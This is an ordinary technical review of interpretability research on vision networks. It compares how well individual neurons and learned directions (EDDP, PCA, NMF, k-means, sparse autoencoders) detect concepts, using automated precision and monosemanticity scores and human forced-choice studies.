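The two sets of detectors do divide up the patches differently. But EDDP-U's losses directly reward giving each patch at least one confident detection and few others, so its good coverage and redundancy mainly show that the training worked. A patch also counts as covered even if the only detector that fires on it has the wrong name.

The firing shares matter more for precision, because a detector that fires only on its strongest patches will usually be more precise. EDDP-U's detectors fire less often than neurons in all five networks. In EfficientNet, Inception-v3 and ResNet50, neurons fire more than three times as often as EDDP-U's detectors, and these three networks have the largest precision gaps. This is what one would expect if thresholds explained part of the gap, but five networks are too few to establish a pattern.

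Thresholds can have a large effect on precision and recall. Doumanoglou and colleagues took the 512 directions that EDDP-C had learned for ResNet18 and used Broden's labels to choose the threshold with the best F1 score for each one. Precision fell from 0.81 to 0.60, and recall rose from 0.20 to 0.43. With the new thresholds, the directions are less precise than the neurons, whose precision is 0.69. Precision alone is therefore not enough to judge which directions are better.

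Another experiment suggests that the directions do matter. They trained 448 detectors for ResNet18 with perpendicular directions and without uncertainty region alignment. The redundancy was 2.25, so each detector fired on about 0.50% of patches, compared with 0.35% for the neurons. The detectors' precision was still about the same as the neurons', at 0.71, and their recall was 0.30, higher than the neurons' 0.20.

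Frequent firing can't explain why these detectors kept their precision. Learned thresholds may still have helped, because they can adapt to how common each concept is.

### Average precision

AP depends only on how a direction ranks the patches, so moving the threshold doesn't change it. For example, when Doumanoglou and colleagues refitted EDDP-C's thresholds, its AP stayed at 0.47.

EDDP-U also has a higher AP than the neurons in all five networks, so thresholds can't explain all of its advantage. The difference ranges from 0.02 in VGG16 to 0.23 in Inception-v3. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet it is 0.08 and 0.07, about half the precision gap or less. AP and precision are on different scales, so comparing the two gaps doesn't show exactly how much of the precision gap comes from thresholds.

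In Inception-v3, the gap in precision between neurons and learned directions depends heavily on the variant of EDDP and the number of clusters. With 2,048 clusters, EDDP-C had an AP of 0.38, compared with 0.31 for neurons and 0.54 for EDDP-U. With 1,792 clusters, EDDP-C reached 0.62, higher than EDDP-U.

Neurons do much better than chance by this measure. Their AP is 0.43, while a random ranking would have an AP of about 0.01, because a typical concept seems to cover about 1% of patches. That percentage is a rough estimate from applying the formula for recall to the average scores in ResNet18, which combines averages over different detectors.

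Learning directions from activations doesn't guarantee a higher AP than the neurons'. PCA learns its directions this way, but with as many directions as neurons, its AP was between 0.10 and 0.18, lower than the neurons' in every network. The uncertainty about which threshold PCA used doesn't affect this comparison.

Thresholds can still affect AP indirectly, because Network Dissection names a detector from its mask, which depends on the threshold. If "snow" best fits the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations, AP measures how well the neuron ranks snow, even if another concept would fit its whole ranking better. The same applies to EDDP's detectors, but their masks come from fitted thresholds. Choosing the name with the highest AP for every detector would remove this difference.

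### Detectors trained with labels

Detectors trained with labels give an idea of how well a single direction in the layer could do. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained such linear classifiers for ResNet18, using a method that Zhou, Sun and colleagues published in 2018. The classifiers cover the concepts that Network Dissection had assigned to EDDP-C's detectors. For each patch with a concept, training used up to 20 patches without it, with extra emphasis on those easily mistaken for the concept.

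| ResNet18 detectors | Precision | Recall | F1 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| EDDP-U | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| EDDP-C | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| EDDP-C, same-name detectors combined | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Trained with labels | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The detectors trained with labels are about as precise as EDDP's but find roughly three times as much of each concept. With about 270 detectors and a redundancy of 3.08, each fires on about 1.1% of patches, more than four times the share for an EDDP-C detector. Firing more often would normally lower precision, so their directions must separate the concepts much better.

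This also qualifies the conclusion of Gale and colleagues, because a layer can contain directions that detect concepts with fairly high precision and recall even if none of its neurons does. EDDP-U's average AP is about a quarter of the way from that of the neurons to that of the detectors trained with labels. That fraction is approximate because each method's AP is averaged over a different set of concepts.

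Some of EDDP's low recall comes from splitting a concept between several detectors. In ResNet18, EDDP-C's 407 labelled detectors have only 269 distinct names. When Doumanoglou and colleagues combined all detectors with the same name, so that the combination fired if any of them did, recall rose from 0.20 to 0.35 and precision fell from 0.81 to 0.73. Neurons share names more often, with 204 distinct names for 414 labelled neurons. Combining them might raise their recall too, but Doumanoglou and colleagues did not report that test.

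## Monosemanticity of neurons and of learned directions

A detector is *monosemantic* if it responds to one concept, and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated ones. No single name fits a polysemantic neuron. For example, if a neuron responds to both dog noses and metal poles, a researcher who calls it a nose detector will misinterpret its response to poles.

### Monosemanticity, precision and class selectivity

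A detector with high precision is often monosemantic, but precision also depends on which labels are available. The neuron that seemed to respond to vertical rails may be monosemantic, but Broden has no label for rails, so the neuron's precision would probably be low for any label. Conversely, a detector that fired on both beds and wardrobes could have perfect precision for "bedroom" without being monosemantic, because scene labels cover whole images.

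Class selectivity is the degree to which a detector responds to only one of the classes the network learned to predict. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk et al., 2023) describes a neuron in Inception-v3 that responds to elliptical shapes in images from many categories. The neuron is monosemantic because it always responds to the same shape, but it isn't class-selective.

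Whether two concepts are unrelated is partly a matter of judgement. Another neuron in the same layer responds to underwater images, some showing coral and similar scenes and others showing scuba divers. O'Mahony and colleagues' method finds one concept or two, depending on how different the images must be to count as separate concepts.

### Polysemantic neurons in vision networks

Researchers usually find polysemantic neurons by looking at the images that activate a neuron most and noticing distinct groups. They have found examples in three convolutional networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses, metal poles and perhaps boats. O'Mahony and colleagues' main example, neuron 35 in Inception-v3, responds to apples and sports. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues,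 2024) describes two ResNet-50 neurons, one that responds to printed letters and orcas, and another that responds to badgers and hot dogs with ketchup and mustard.

It is less clear how common polysemantic neurons are. O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they analysed in a late layer of Inception-v3. Dreyer and colleagues found clear signs of it in a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's penultimate layer, and concluded that most neurons there are rather monosemantic. The networks may differ, but the studies also used different criteria. A method fine enough to separate divers from coral will count more polysemantic neurons than one that looks for two clearly separate groups.

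### Superposition

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. A space with 512 dimensions can contain only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can contain many more that are nearly perpendicular. A layer with 512 neurons could therefore give each of several thousand concepts its own direction. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, reading one concept also picks up a little of the others. The total interference stays small if only a few concepts occur in each patch.

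Superposition makes some polysemantic neurons unavoidable. If each of 600 concepts activates at least one of 512 neurons, at least one neuron must respond to more than one concept.

Black and colleagues give an example of how a network could still use such neurons. Neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Suppose each neuron has the value 1 for any of its concepts and 0 otherwise, and a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(A + B − 1). This neuron outputs 1 for a car wheel and 0 for a cat ear or a dumbbell alone, so the ReLU has removed the interference. It would also output 1 for a cat ear and a dumbbell in the same patch, but this rarely happens. The direction (1, 1) with a threshold of 1.5 is therefore a good wheel detector, although neither A nor B is one alone.

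Superposition therefore predicts that many neurons are polysemantic and that some directions between the neuron axes are more monosemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes superposition as pushing concepts out of alignment with individual neurons and a privileged basis as pulling them into alignment. Both effects can occur in one layer, so a few monosemantic neurons don't refute the superposition hypothesis. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) notes that some kinds of visual cell, such as face-selective cells, recur across individuals and species, which suggests that some prominent features reliably get dedicated neurons.

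Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and encodes two concepts, along the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the layer has one neuron per concept, because the directions don't line up with individual neurons. Showing superposition requires evidence that a layer encodes more concepts than it has neurons, which is much harder than finding neurons whose top images show different concepts.

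### A measure based on CLIP embeddings

To measure monosemanticity without labels, Doumanoglou and colleagues use CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. CLIP turns an image into an embedding, and images with similar content tend to have embeddings close together. Their measure, M, has three steps:

1. For each detector, take the 100 validation images on which it is most confident.
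2. Crop each image to a rectangle around the region where the detector finds its concept.
3. Compute the CLIP embeddings of the crops, and average the distances between all 4,950 pairs.

M is the average of the results over all detectors:

M = average over detectors i of ( average over pairs k ≠ l of ‖e_k − e_l‖ )

Here e_k and e_l are the embeddings of two of detector i's crops. A lower M is better because it means a typical detector's top crops are more alike. The table gives the scores when the number of directions equals the number of neurons.

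| Network | Neurons | EDDP-U | EDDP-C | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 7.02 | 6.66 | 6.73 | 7.50 |
| EfficientNet | 7.35 | 6.81 | 6.88 | 7.44 |
| Inception-v3 | 7.35 | 6.95 | 7.09 | 7.38 |
| VGG16 | 7.50 | 6.95 | 7.09 | 7.87 |
| ResNet50 | 6.97 | 6.29 | 6.61 | 7.35 |

EDDP-U has the lowest M in all five networks, between 5% and 10% below that of the neurons. The size of these gaps is hard to interpret because M has no natural scale and the scores are reported without standard deviations. As a rough reference, the neurons' M in Inception-v3 is only 0.03 better than PCA's, although their precision is more than twice as high (0.58 against 0.26). Small differences in M can therefore accompany large differences in precision.

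In one respect, M is fairer to neurons than precision is, because M depends mainly on how a detector ranks the images. The fixed 0.5% threshold therefore matters less, though it may still affect the size of the crops.

The gap between neurons and learned directions can also arise without superposition. In a separate test, Doumanoglou and colleagues trained perpendicular directions, which can't outnumber the neurons. Their M was 6.44 in ResNet18, 7.00 in EfficientNet and 6.47 in ResNet50, better than that of the neurons in each network. The comparison isn't exact, because each set had one eighth fewer directions than the layer had neurons. But it suggests that neurons can do worse because concepts don't line up with individual neurons, even if there are no more concepts than neurons.

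### Where M and precision disagree

VGG16 has one of the largest gaps in M, at 0.55, but EDDP-U's precision there is only 0.03 higher than the neurons'. The labels probably explain part of this. Most of EDDP-U's labels are object parts, and a detector that confuses neighbouring parts loses precision even if their crops have similar CLIP embeddings. M also covers only the top 100 images, whereas precision covers every patch on which a detector fires, so the detectors could be consistent on their top images and make more errors on the rest.

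A less favourable explanation is that EDDP-U found many versions of the same few concepts. Its part detectors in VGG16 share only 14 names. If crops of those parts have similar embeddings, having many such detectors would lower the average M even if each were no purer than a neuron for the same part. Comparing M only between neurons and learned detectors with the same name would help distinguish these explanations.

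The two measures can even rank methods in opposite orders. For ResNet18, Doumanoglou and colleagues compared the perpendicular directions with three variants that dropped this constraint:

| ResNet18, 448 directions | Precision | M |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | 0.71 | 6.44 |
| Not perpendicular, no new losses | 0.88 | 6.57 |
| With a stronger sparsity loss | 0.85 | 6.57 |
| With a limit on cluster size as well | 0.83 | 6.64 |

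The perpendicular directions have the best M and the lowest precision. They fire on about twice as many patches as the detectors in the second row, which tends to lower precision but has little effect on the top 100 images. But in EfficientNet, the perpendicular directions are worst on both measures.

### One loose concept or two tight ones

M is an average distance, so it can't show whether a detector's images form one group or several. Suppose 50 of a neuron's top crops show wheels and the other 50 show faces. Crops of the same kind are 5 apart, and a wheel and a face are 9 apart. There are 2,450 pairs of the same kind and 2,500 mixed pairs, so the average distance is

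(2,450 × 5 + 2,500 × 9) / 4,950 = 7.02

A monosemantic detector for a varied concept, such as "furniture", would get the same score if its crops were 7.02 apart on average. M can also rank a detector that mixes concepts above a monosemantic one. With 90 wheels and 10 faces, the average distance falls to 5.73, which is a better score than that of a monosemantic detector whose crops are 6.5 apart on average.

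Dreyer and colleagues, whose work inspired M, use a measure that handles the half-and-half case better. They divide a neuron's 100 crops into two groups by k-means clustering of the crops' CLIP embeddings, then subtract the average distance within groups from the average distance between them. In the example, k-means should recover the wheels and the faces, and the difference is 9 − 5 = 4. If the crops all showed a single loose concept, the two groups would be hard to separate, and the difference would be much smaller.

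This measure works less well with three concepts, because k-means has to put two of them in one group. If each concept has about the same number of crops and the distances are the same as before, the difference falls from 4 to about 2.4. Dreyer and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 neuron with three apparent concepts whose crops remained far apart after they were divided into two groups.

Both measures also rely on CLIP similarity. One ResNet-50 neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in toy windmills and dogs' ears. The CLIP embeddings of the dogs are far from those of the windmills, so the neuron looks polysemantic, although it may detect a single shape. The same could be true of the Inception-v3 neuron for elliptical shapes. M therefore favours detectors for recognisable objects over those for abstract patterns, and it isn't known whether this affects neurons and learned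 directions equally.

### Splitting neurons into concepts

Some methods start with a polysemantic neuron and try to separate its concepts. O'Mahony and colleagues take the 100 images that activate a neuron most and average each channel over all positions, which gives one vector per image. They cluster these vectors, remove outliers and very small clusters, and average each remaining cluster. The averages, rescaled to length 1, are the neuron's *concept vectors*.

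For neuron 35, this gives one vector for apples and another for sports. O'Mahony and colleagues looked for the images with the highest values along each vector and found that the two themes were separated. They also report that the images in a cluster have much higher values along their concept vector than along the neuron's axis. This is weaker evidence because some advantage is guaranteed: among all unit vectors, the one that points along the average of a set of embeddings has the highest average inner product with them.

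Dreyer and colleagues separate a neuron's concepts by their causes instead. For each top image, they estimate how much every neuron i in the previous layer contributed to neuron k:

R_i = A_i × ∂A_k/∂A_i

A_i is the earlier neuron's activation, and the derivative is the rate at which neuron k's activation changes with A_i. The PURE method clusters the lists of contributions and treats each cluster as a "virtual" neuron. For example, it splits one ResNet-50 neuron into a virtual neuron for hairy dogs and another for mazes.

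Contributions are more specific to the neuron than the layer's activations are, because the activations depend on everything in the image. For example, one neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, and some of its top images also contain aeroplanes or boats. Clustering by activations exaggerates the differences between these images, although the neuron responds to the same thing in all of them. In ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, PURE produced groups that were better separated, as measured with CLIP, than the groups produced from activations.

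A virtual neuron combines a neuron with a rule for deciding which part of the previous layer activated it, so it is not a direction in the neuron's own layer. When PURE works, this suggests that the previous layer still separates the two concepts and that the neuron adds them together.

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, turn this idea into an exact decomposition of the weights. Suppose a neuron computes 2a + 2b + c before its ReLU, where a is high for dogs, b is high for violins, and c is about equally high for both. DUNE can split it into two subunits:

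- 2a + 0.5c, for dogs
- 2b + 0.5c, for violins

DUNE's subunits always add up to the original value, so the network's predictions don't change. The method finds the groups of contributions and chooses how many groups there are. It needs no labels, unlike the earlier method in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), which splits channels into a separate channel for each concept. Bağcı and colleagues report that DUNE's subunits match or exceed the monosemanticity of those from other methods. DUNE applies to both convolutional networks and vision transformers, but their illustrated example comes from DINOv2, a transformer.

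### Clusters and NMF directions

Black and colleagues looked for monosemantic parts of activation space without starting from neurons. They clustered the activations of one branch of an InceptionV1 layer and found that most clusters had a single theme, such as a particular type of animal. But a cluster is a region of the space, and a small enough region will usually contain similar images. The clusters show that the layer places similar images near each other, but they don't provide a direction for each concept.

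They also used NMF to find directions in InceptionV1 and in the language model GPT-2 Small. These directions seemed largely monosemantic, although the neurons often didn't. The evidence is mostly examples and plots, and the more detailed ones are from GPT-2 Small.

The 2025 comparison supports NMF less strongly. In ResNet18, NMF's M was 6.88 with 384 factors and 6.96 with 448, compared with 7.02 for the 512 neurons. The gaps were also small in Inception-v3, VGG16 and ResNet50. One would expect this if NMF approaches the neuron axes as its number of factors approaches the number of neurons. Black and colleagues used only 64 factors for the language model, which makes NMF more likely to combine neurons.

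*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* compares several kinds of direction by the average similarity of their top five images. In an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, directions from cosine k-means scored higher than the 256 neurons and higher than directions from PCA, NMF and a sparse autoencoder. When the researchers divided the neurons into a more and a less interpretable half, k-means found better directions in both halves. So even neurons that look interpretable may not lie along the best available directions.

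This result is also a reason not to dismiss k-means, which Doumanoglou and colleagues excluded on theoretical grounds. But k-means is designed to group similar activations, so testing it on an early layer with a score based on five images favours it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the most direct response to superposition, because they can learn more directions than a layer has neurons. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector x as a sum of features:

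x ≈ b + f_1(x) d_1 + … + f_m(x) d_m

Each d_i is a learned direction, b is a constant, and f_i(x) is the activation of feature i. In the simplest version, an encoder computes f_i(x) as the ReLU of a weighted sum of the neuron activations minus a threshold. Each feature is a concept detector with its own decoding direction. Training reduces both the approximation error and the sum of the feature activations, so that only a few features are active at once.

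In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the convolutional network InceptionV1, using two to eight times as many features as neurons. Earlier researchers had found a neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations. Its activation came mainly from three features: one for each orientation and one that responded to both. The feature that responded to both might have been a failure of the autoencoder, so Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. That feature became weaker and the other two became stronger, which fits the idea that the neuron combines two separate concepts.

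The autoencoder also found curve detectors for orientations that no individual neuron covers. Inspecting only the neurons would suggest that the network can't detect those curves well. Gorton checked images at ten levels of activation, not just the highest, but presents the results as examples rather than as a systematic comparison.

In the first experiments on the layer with the double-curve neuron, each autoencoder covered only one branch of the layer. Later autoencoders covered all branches and showed that many features are spread across them, so the first ones had probably missed some superposition. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also gives examples of superposition across layers.

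Sparse autoencoder features can also be polysemantic. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the final stage of a ConvNeXt convolutional network trained to classify aircraft. Several features matched recognisable aircraft structures, but others were polysemantic, and the features located concepts only roughly.

The largest reported advantage of learned directions over neurons comes from a transformer. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures the average similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images strongly activate the neuron or feature. In the tested layers of CLIP's image encoder, the best neuron scored 0.01. The best feature of a standard sparse autoencoder with as many features as neurons scored between 0.57 and 0.73.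 The best scores rose towards 1 for larger autoencoders, although the best of a larger set of features tends to score higher anyway.

Much of this gap may come from how the score treats neurons that are rarely inactive. It rescales each neuron's activations to run from 0 to 1 and weights each pair of images by the product of their values. Suppose 10 images out of 1,000 show parrots. If a neuron's rescaled value is 1 on parrots, 0 on one other image and 0.5 on the rest, pairs of parrots get less than 0.04% of the weight. They get all of it for a feature that is 1 on parrots and 0 elsewhere. Both have the same top ten images, but the neuron's score is close to that of a random set of images, while the feature's is high. The original neurons in this test have no ReLU to set low values to zero, so the same score might show a smaller gap in a convolutional layer.

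The choice of score can also change which features are judged interpretable. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested sparse autoencoders on three vision transformers using this similarity score and several standard measures, such as approximation error and sparsity. They also had a language model describe each feature from captions of image patches, then use the description to predict the feature's activation on other images. The standard measures did not correlate with one another or with the accuracy of these predictions. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) likewise distinguishes measures of how well an autoencoder preserves the original embeddings from measures of whether its features have a clear meaning. No comparable study has tested whether M agrees with other label-free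 scores on the directions of a convolutional network.

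## Human tests of neurons and of learned directions

Doumanoglou and colleagues scored their detectors with Broden labels and CLIP, not with human judges. A detector could score well on both and still confuse people who look at its images. Other researchers have asked people to judge neurons and learned directions, mostly with one kind of task.

### The forced-choice task

In the forced-choice task, a participant sees two panels of nine images each. The images in one panel strongly activate a neuron or a direction, and those in the other activate it weakly or not at all. Between the panels are two new images, and the participant picks the one that belongs with the strongly activating images. *Local vs Distributed Representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) credits Borowski and colleagues (2021) with the first such test, which used neurons in InceptionV1.

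A participant who guesses at random is right half the time, so an accuracy of 80% is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose participants recognise the pattern in a share k of trials and guess in the rest, with a probability g of guessing correctly. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g)

With g = 0.5, an accuracy of 80% means that people recognised the pattern in 60% of trials.

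Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran the task with 767 neurons from nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), collecting more than 130,000 responses. Neurons were no easier to interpret in larger networks or in networks trained on more images, and they seemed harder to interpret in the newest networks than in older ones. However, the study tested only neurons. The newer networks may represent concepts that are harder to understand, or they may represent the same concepts along directions that don't line up with single neurons.

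A correct answer shows that nine examples were enough to tell a strongly activating image from a weakly activating one, but not that the neuron is monosemantic. If half of a neuron's top images show wheels and half show faces, the chance that all nine examples are of the same kind is 0.4%, so a participant will almost always see both kinds and can match the new image to either.

The task also leaves out medium activations. Colin and colleagues drew the strongly activating images from the top 150 of 50,000 and the weakly activating ones from the bottom 20.

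People can also find the answer by elimination. If the weakly activating images include monkeys and one of the new images shows a monkey, the other is probably correct, whatever the strongly activating images have in common. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues measured how much this helps by replacing the strongly activating images with images from the middle of each neuron's ranking, which give little information about what the neuron detects. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

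They argue that this changes how the two networks compare. In the 2023 results, ResNet-50 had higher accuracy (83%) than ViT-B/32 (80%), but ViT-B/32 was further above its own baseline, by about 26 points compared with 23. This reversal depends on subtracting the baselines. If the baselines are instead used as g in the formula, k is 58% for ResNet-50 and 57% for ViT-B/32, so the networks look about equal.

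### Neurons and NMF directions

Colin and colleagues used the forced-choice task to compare neurons with learned directions. The 2024 version of their paper covered a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The published version, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026), added VGG16.

In ResNet50, they started with 80 neurons from 43 layers, based on the ones that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had tested. They then learned a direction to go with each neuron:

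1. Find the 300 images that activate the neuron most.
2. Use NMF to express the layer's activations on these images in terms of ten factors.
3. Keep the factor that is most often the strongest across the 300 images.

For a neuron that responds to both apples and sports, this might produce a direction for sports alone. Colin and colleagues kept the most frequent factor because a randomly chosen one might be noise. Choosing the factor with the largest effect on predictions would have favoured the learned directions, since the neurons were not chosen that way. Their choice is reasonable, but the most frequent factor may also be one of the clearest, so the test does not show that all ten factors are easy to understand. It does show that people can often understand part of a neuron's response more easily than the whole.

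Three experiments had a total of 560 participants, recruited online. Each judged either 40 neurons or 40 learned directions, and 393 passed the practice and attention checks. The published version reports 481 participants across both networks.

Experiment I used the standard task. Experiment II made elimination harder by matching what the two panels showed. If the strongly activating images showed terriers, for example, the researchers looked for terriers among the 400 images with the weakest activations. If there weren't enough, they tried a broader category such as dogs. Experiment III added synthetic images to the natural ones, generated to activate the neuron or direction strongly.

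The table gives the ResNet50 results. The last two columns apply the formula for k with g = 0.5.

| Experiment | Accuracy, neurons | Accuracy, directions | k, neurons | k, directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: standard | 78.8% | 83.5% | 58% | 67% |
| II: matched subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% | 52% | 70% |
| III: synthetic pictures added | 74.1% | 80.0% | 48% | 60% |

Learned directions did better than single neurons in all three experiments. The statistical analysis accounted for differences between participants and between the neurons or directions they judged. The gap was barely significant in Experiment I (p = 0.04) and much clearer in Experiment II (p < 0.001).

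The gap in Experiment I is modest compared with the variation between studies. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had found an accuracy of about 83% for nearly the same ResNet50 neurons, 4 points higher than in Experiment I and about the same as for learned directions. Scores from different studies are therefore a poor basis for comparing neurons with directions.

The advantage of learned directions grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points in Experiment II, though it should have shrunk if elimination explained it. The increase was not statistically significant, and the matching was often only approximate, so it is unclear whether elimination had made the advantage look smaller than it was.

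The advantage of learned directions over neurons increased with depth in all three experiments. According to the fitted model for Experiment I, directions became easier to interpret in deeper layers, and neurons became only slightly easier. In Experiment II, neurons became slightly harder to interpret with depth, and participants' accuracy on neurons in the last block of layers was much lower than in Experiment I. Neurons in this block often respond to particular object classes, so participants in Experiment I may have relied more on elimination there.

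The published version reports that, overall, learned directions were easier to interpret than neurons in both networks, especially in deeper layers. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16, but only when participants judged learned directions. Colin and colleagues attribute this to ResNet50's concepts lining up less well with single neurons. Doumanoglou and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since EDDP-U's precision advantage over neurons was much larger in ResNet50 than in VGG16. However, their ResNet50 was a different trained network, which had learned to classify actions in videos.

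The human results favour NMF more than the automated ones do. In the 2025 comparison, NMF's monosemanticity score M was only slightly better than the neurons'. However, the two studies used NMF very differently. Doumanoglou and colleagues fitted hundreds of factors to a whole image set, which can bring the factors close to the neuron axes. Colin and colleagues fitted only ten factors to the top images of one neuron, so most factors had to combine several neurons. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how people would judge NMF factors for a whole layer, or EDDP's directions.

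### Principal components in AlexNet

In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025), Dey, Taylor and colleagues used a different task to compare neurons with principal components, the directions that PCA finds. For each neuron or component, they made one visualisation of how the images change along it and another with the same content in random order. The 22 participants had to pick the one with a coherent transition from left to right.

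Principal components were easier on average in every layer of AlexNet, with the largest differences in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. This task has an advantage over the forced-choice task because it covers a range of values along a direction. However, people could recognise a smooth transition from dark to bright images, or from blue to green ones, even if the direction didn't correspond to any object or part.

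Automated scores gave the opposite result. In Doumanoglou and colleagues' comparison, PCA had lower average precision and worse monosemanticity than the neurons in all five networks. The choice of components may explain some of this disagreement. Dey and colleagues focused on the components and neurons with the highest variance, while Doumanoglou and colleagues averaged over as many components as there were neurons, including hundreds with little variance, which may be mostly noise.

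In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, the top 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance, while it takes 2,782 neurons to account for the same share. Someone who can inspect only 50 directions would therefore see far more of the layer's variation with PCA than with individual neurons. They could still miss rare concepts, which add little variance.

### Replacing human judges with a similarity score

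Human tests are expensive. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, put the cost of the 2023 experiments at $12,000. They proposed an automatic *interpretability index* instead, based on the five images x_1 to x_5 with the highest values along a direction u:

II(u) = (1/5) Σ_j Σ_k sim(x_j, x_k)

Here sim measures how similar two images are. The main measure used was LPIPS, which compares a pretrained image network's responses to the two images at several layers and combines the differences using learned weights.

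To check LPIPS against human judgement, they had it perform the forced-choice task. For each of the two new images, the program found the highest similarity to any of the nine strongly activating images, then chose the new image with the higher value. They compared its choices with those of the participants in the 2023 study, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement reached 0.71 in the first two blocks of ResNet50 and was lower in later blocks.

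This agreement is moderate and was measured only for neurons, because the 2023 study had no human data on learned directions. Klindt and colleagues then used the index to compare neurons with k-means directions in a different network, the ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. They used only its first block because LPIPS had worked best in early layers.

The k-means directions scored higher, even when learned only from the more interpretable half of the neurons. In human tests, Colin and colleagues found that the advantage of learned directions was concentrated in deeper layers, which gives less support for an advantage this early in the network. But their directions came from NMF and a network trained on ImageNet, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

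Klindt and colleagues also made the forced-choice task harder by using images with less extreme activations. The program's accuracy fell for both neurons and k-means directions but remained higher for the directions, whether it compared images by average colour, LPIPS or class label. The directions' advantage was largest for colour and smallest for class labels, so it seems to come partly from their top images having more similar colours. People can also use colour to choose the right image without understanding anything else about the direction.

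An untrained network showed a similar gap between neurons and k-means directions. Images that look alike tend to produce similar activations even when the filters are random, and k-means can group them. So finding directions with more coherent images is not enough to show that the network has learned concepts along them. Training still changed what the directions captured. Matching by colour worked best before training, and matching by class label worked better afterwards.

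Klindt and colleagues tested whether simple combinations could also help. For each of the 32,640 pairs among 256 neurons, they added the two neurons' rescaled values and recalculated the index. Most sums scored lower than the better neuron of the pair, but a substantial fraction scored higher. Some of the highest scores may be due to chance, because the index uses only five images and there were many pairs.

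The most interpretable neurons gained least from being paired with their best partner, which suggests that adding another neuron mostly dilutes their response. The k-means directions could still improve on these neurons because they could combine many neurons with different weights.

Later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) tested another automatic score on more than 70 million neurons from 835 vision models in *Measuring Per-unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The score correlates well with human results, and they checked it with a new human experiment. More accurate models tended to have less interpretable neurons, and neurons also tended to become less interpretable as a model grew more accurate during training. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* attributes most of the differences between models to a group of very uninterpretable neurons, which it links to superposition. A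 network's average score may therefore depend heavily on its least interpretable neurons.

Network Dissection reported different results, at least for older networks. ResNet, which is much more accurate than AlexNet, had the most unique detectors, and AlexNet had the fewest. The two scores measure different things, since a network can have neurons for many labelled concepts and still have a large share of neurons that make no sense to people.

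### Locating and describing a direction's concept

The 2026 study *Capability ≠ Interpretability* uses two tasks that participants can't solve by elimination. In both tasks, participants first see a synthetic picture and nine images that strongly activate a direction, with heatmaps showing where the direction is active.

In the first task, participants click where they expect the direction to be active in a new image. The score compares the activation at the clicked pixel with the rest of the image. If p is the share of pixels with a lower activation than the clicked one, and m is the share with an activation below the image's mean, the score s is

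s = 0.5p/m, if p < m

s = 0.5 + 0.5(p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

Suppose the direction is active in only a small region, so that 80% of pixels are below the mean activation. A click on a pixel more active than 90% of the image then scores 0.75, and a click on one more active than 40% scores 0.25. Random clicks would average 0.35 here, although Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance. Because random clicks score lower on average when the active region is small, this score does not automatically favour directions that are active in only one place.

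In the second task, participants describe the concept in their own words and rate their confidence. The researchers use CLIP to measure how well each description matches the images, and a language model to measure how closely different people's descriptions agree.

The study covered six vision transformers, and 377 participants passed the quality checks. All the directions came from sparse autoencoders, so the study doesn't compare them with neurons. In the clicking task, the larger of two models trained on class labels scored 86 out of 100. Four foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data) scored between 71 and 80.

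Participants' confidence did not predict these scores well. They were most confident about DINOv2's directions, but DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicking and the least agreement between descriptions. Similarly, a researcher who names a neuron after its top images may find the name obvious even if other people would choose a different one.

Colin and colleagues also criticise Network Dissection for equating interpretability with matching a labelled concept. The human ratings of AlexNet's first layer support their point, since people could describe most of its neurons but rejected most of Network Dissection's labels for them.

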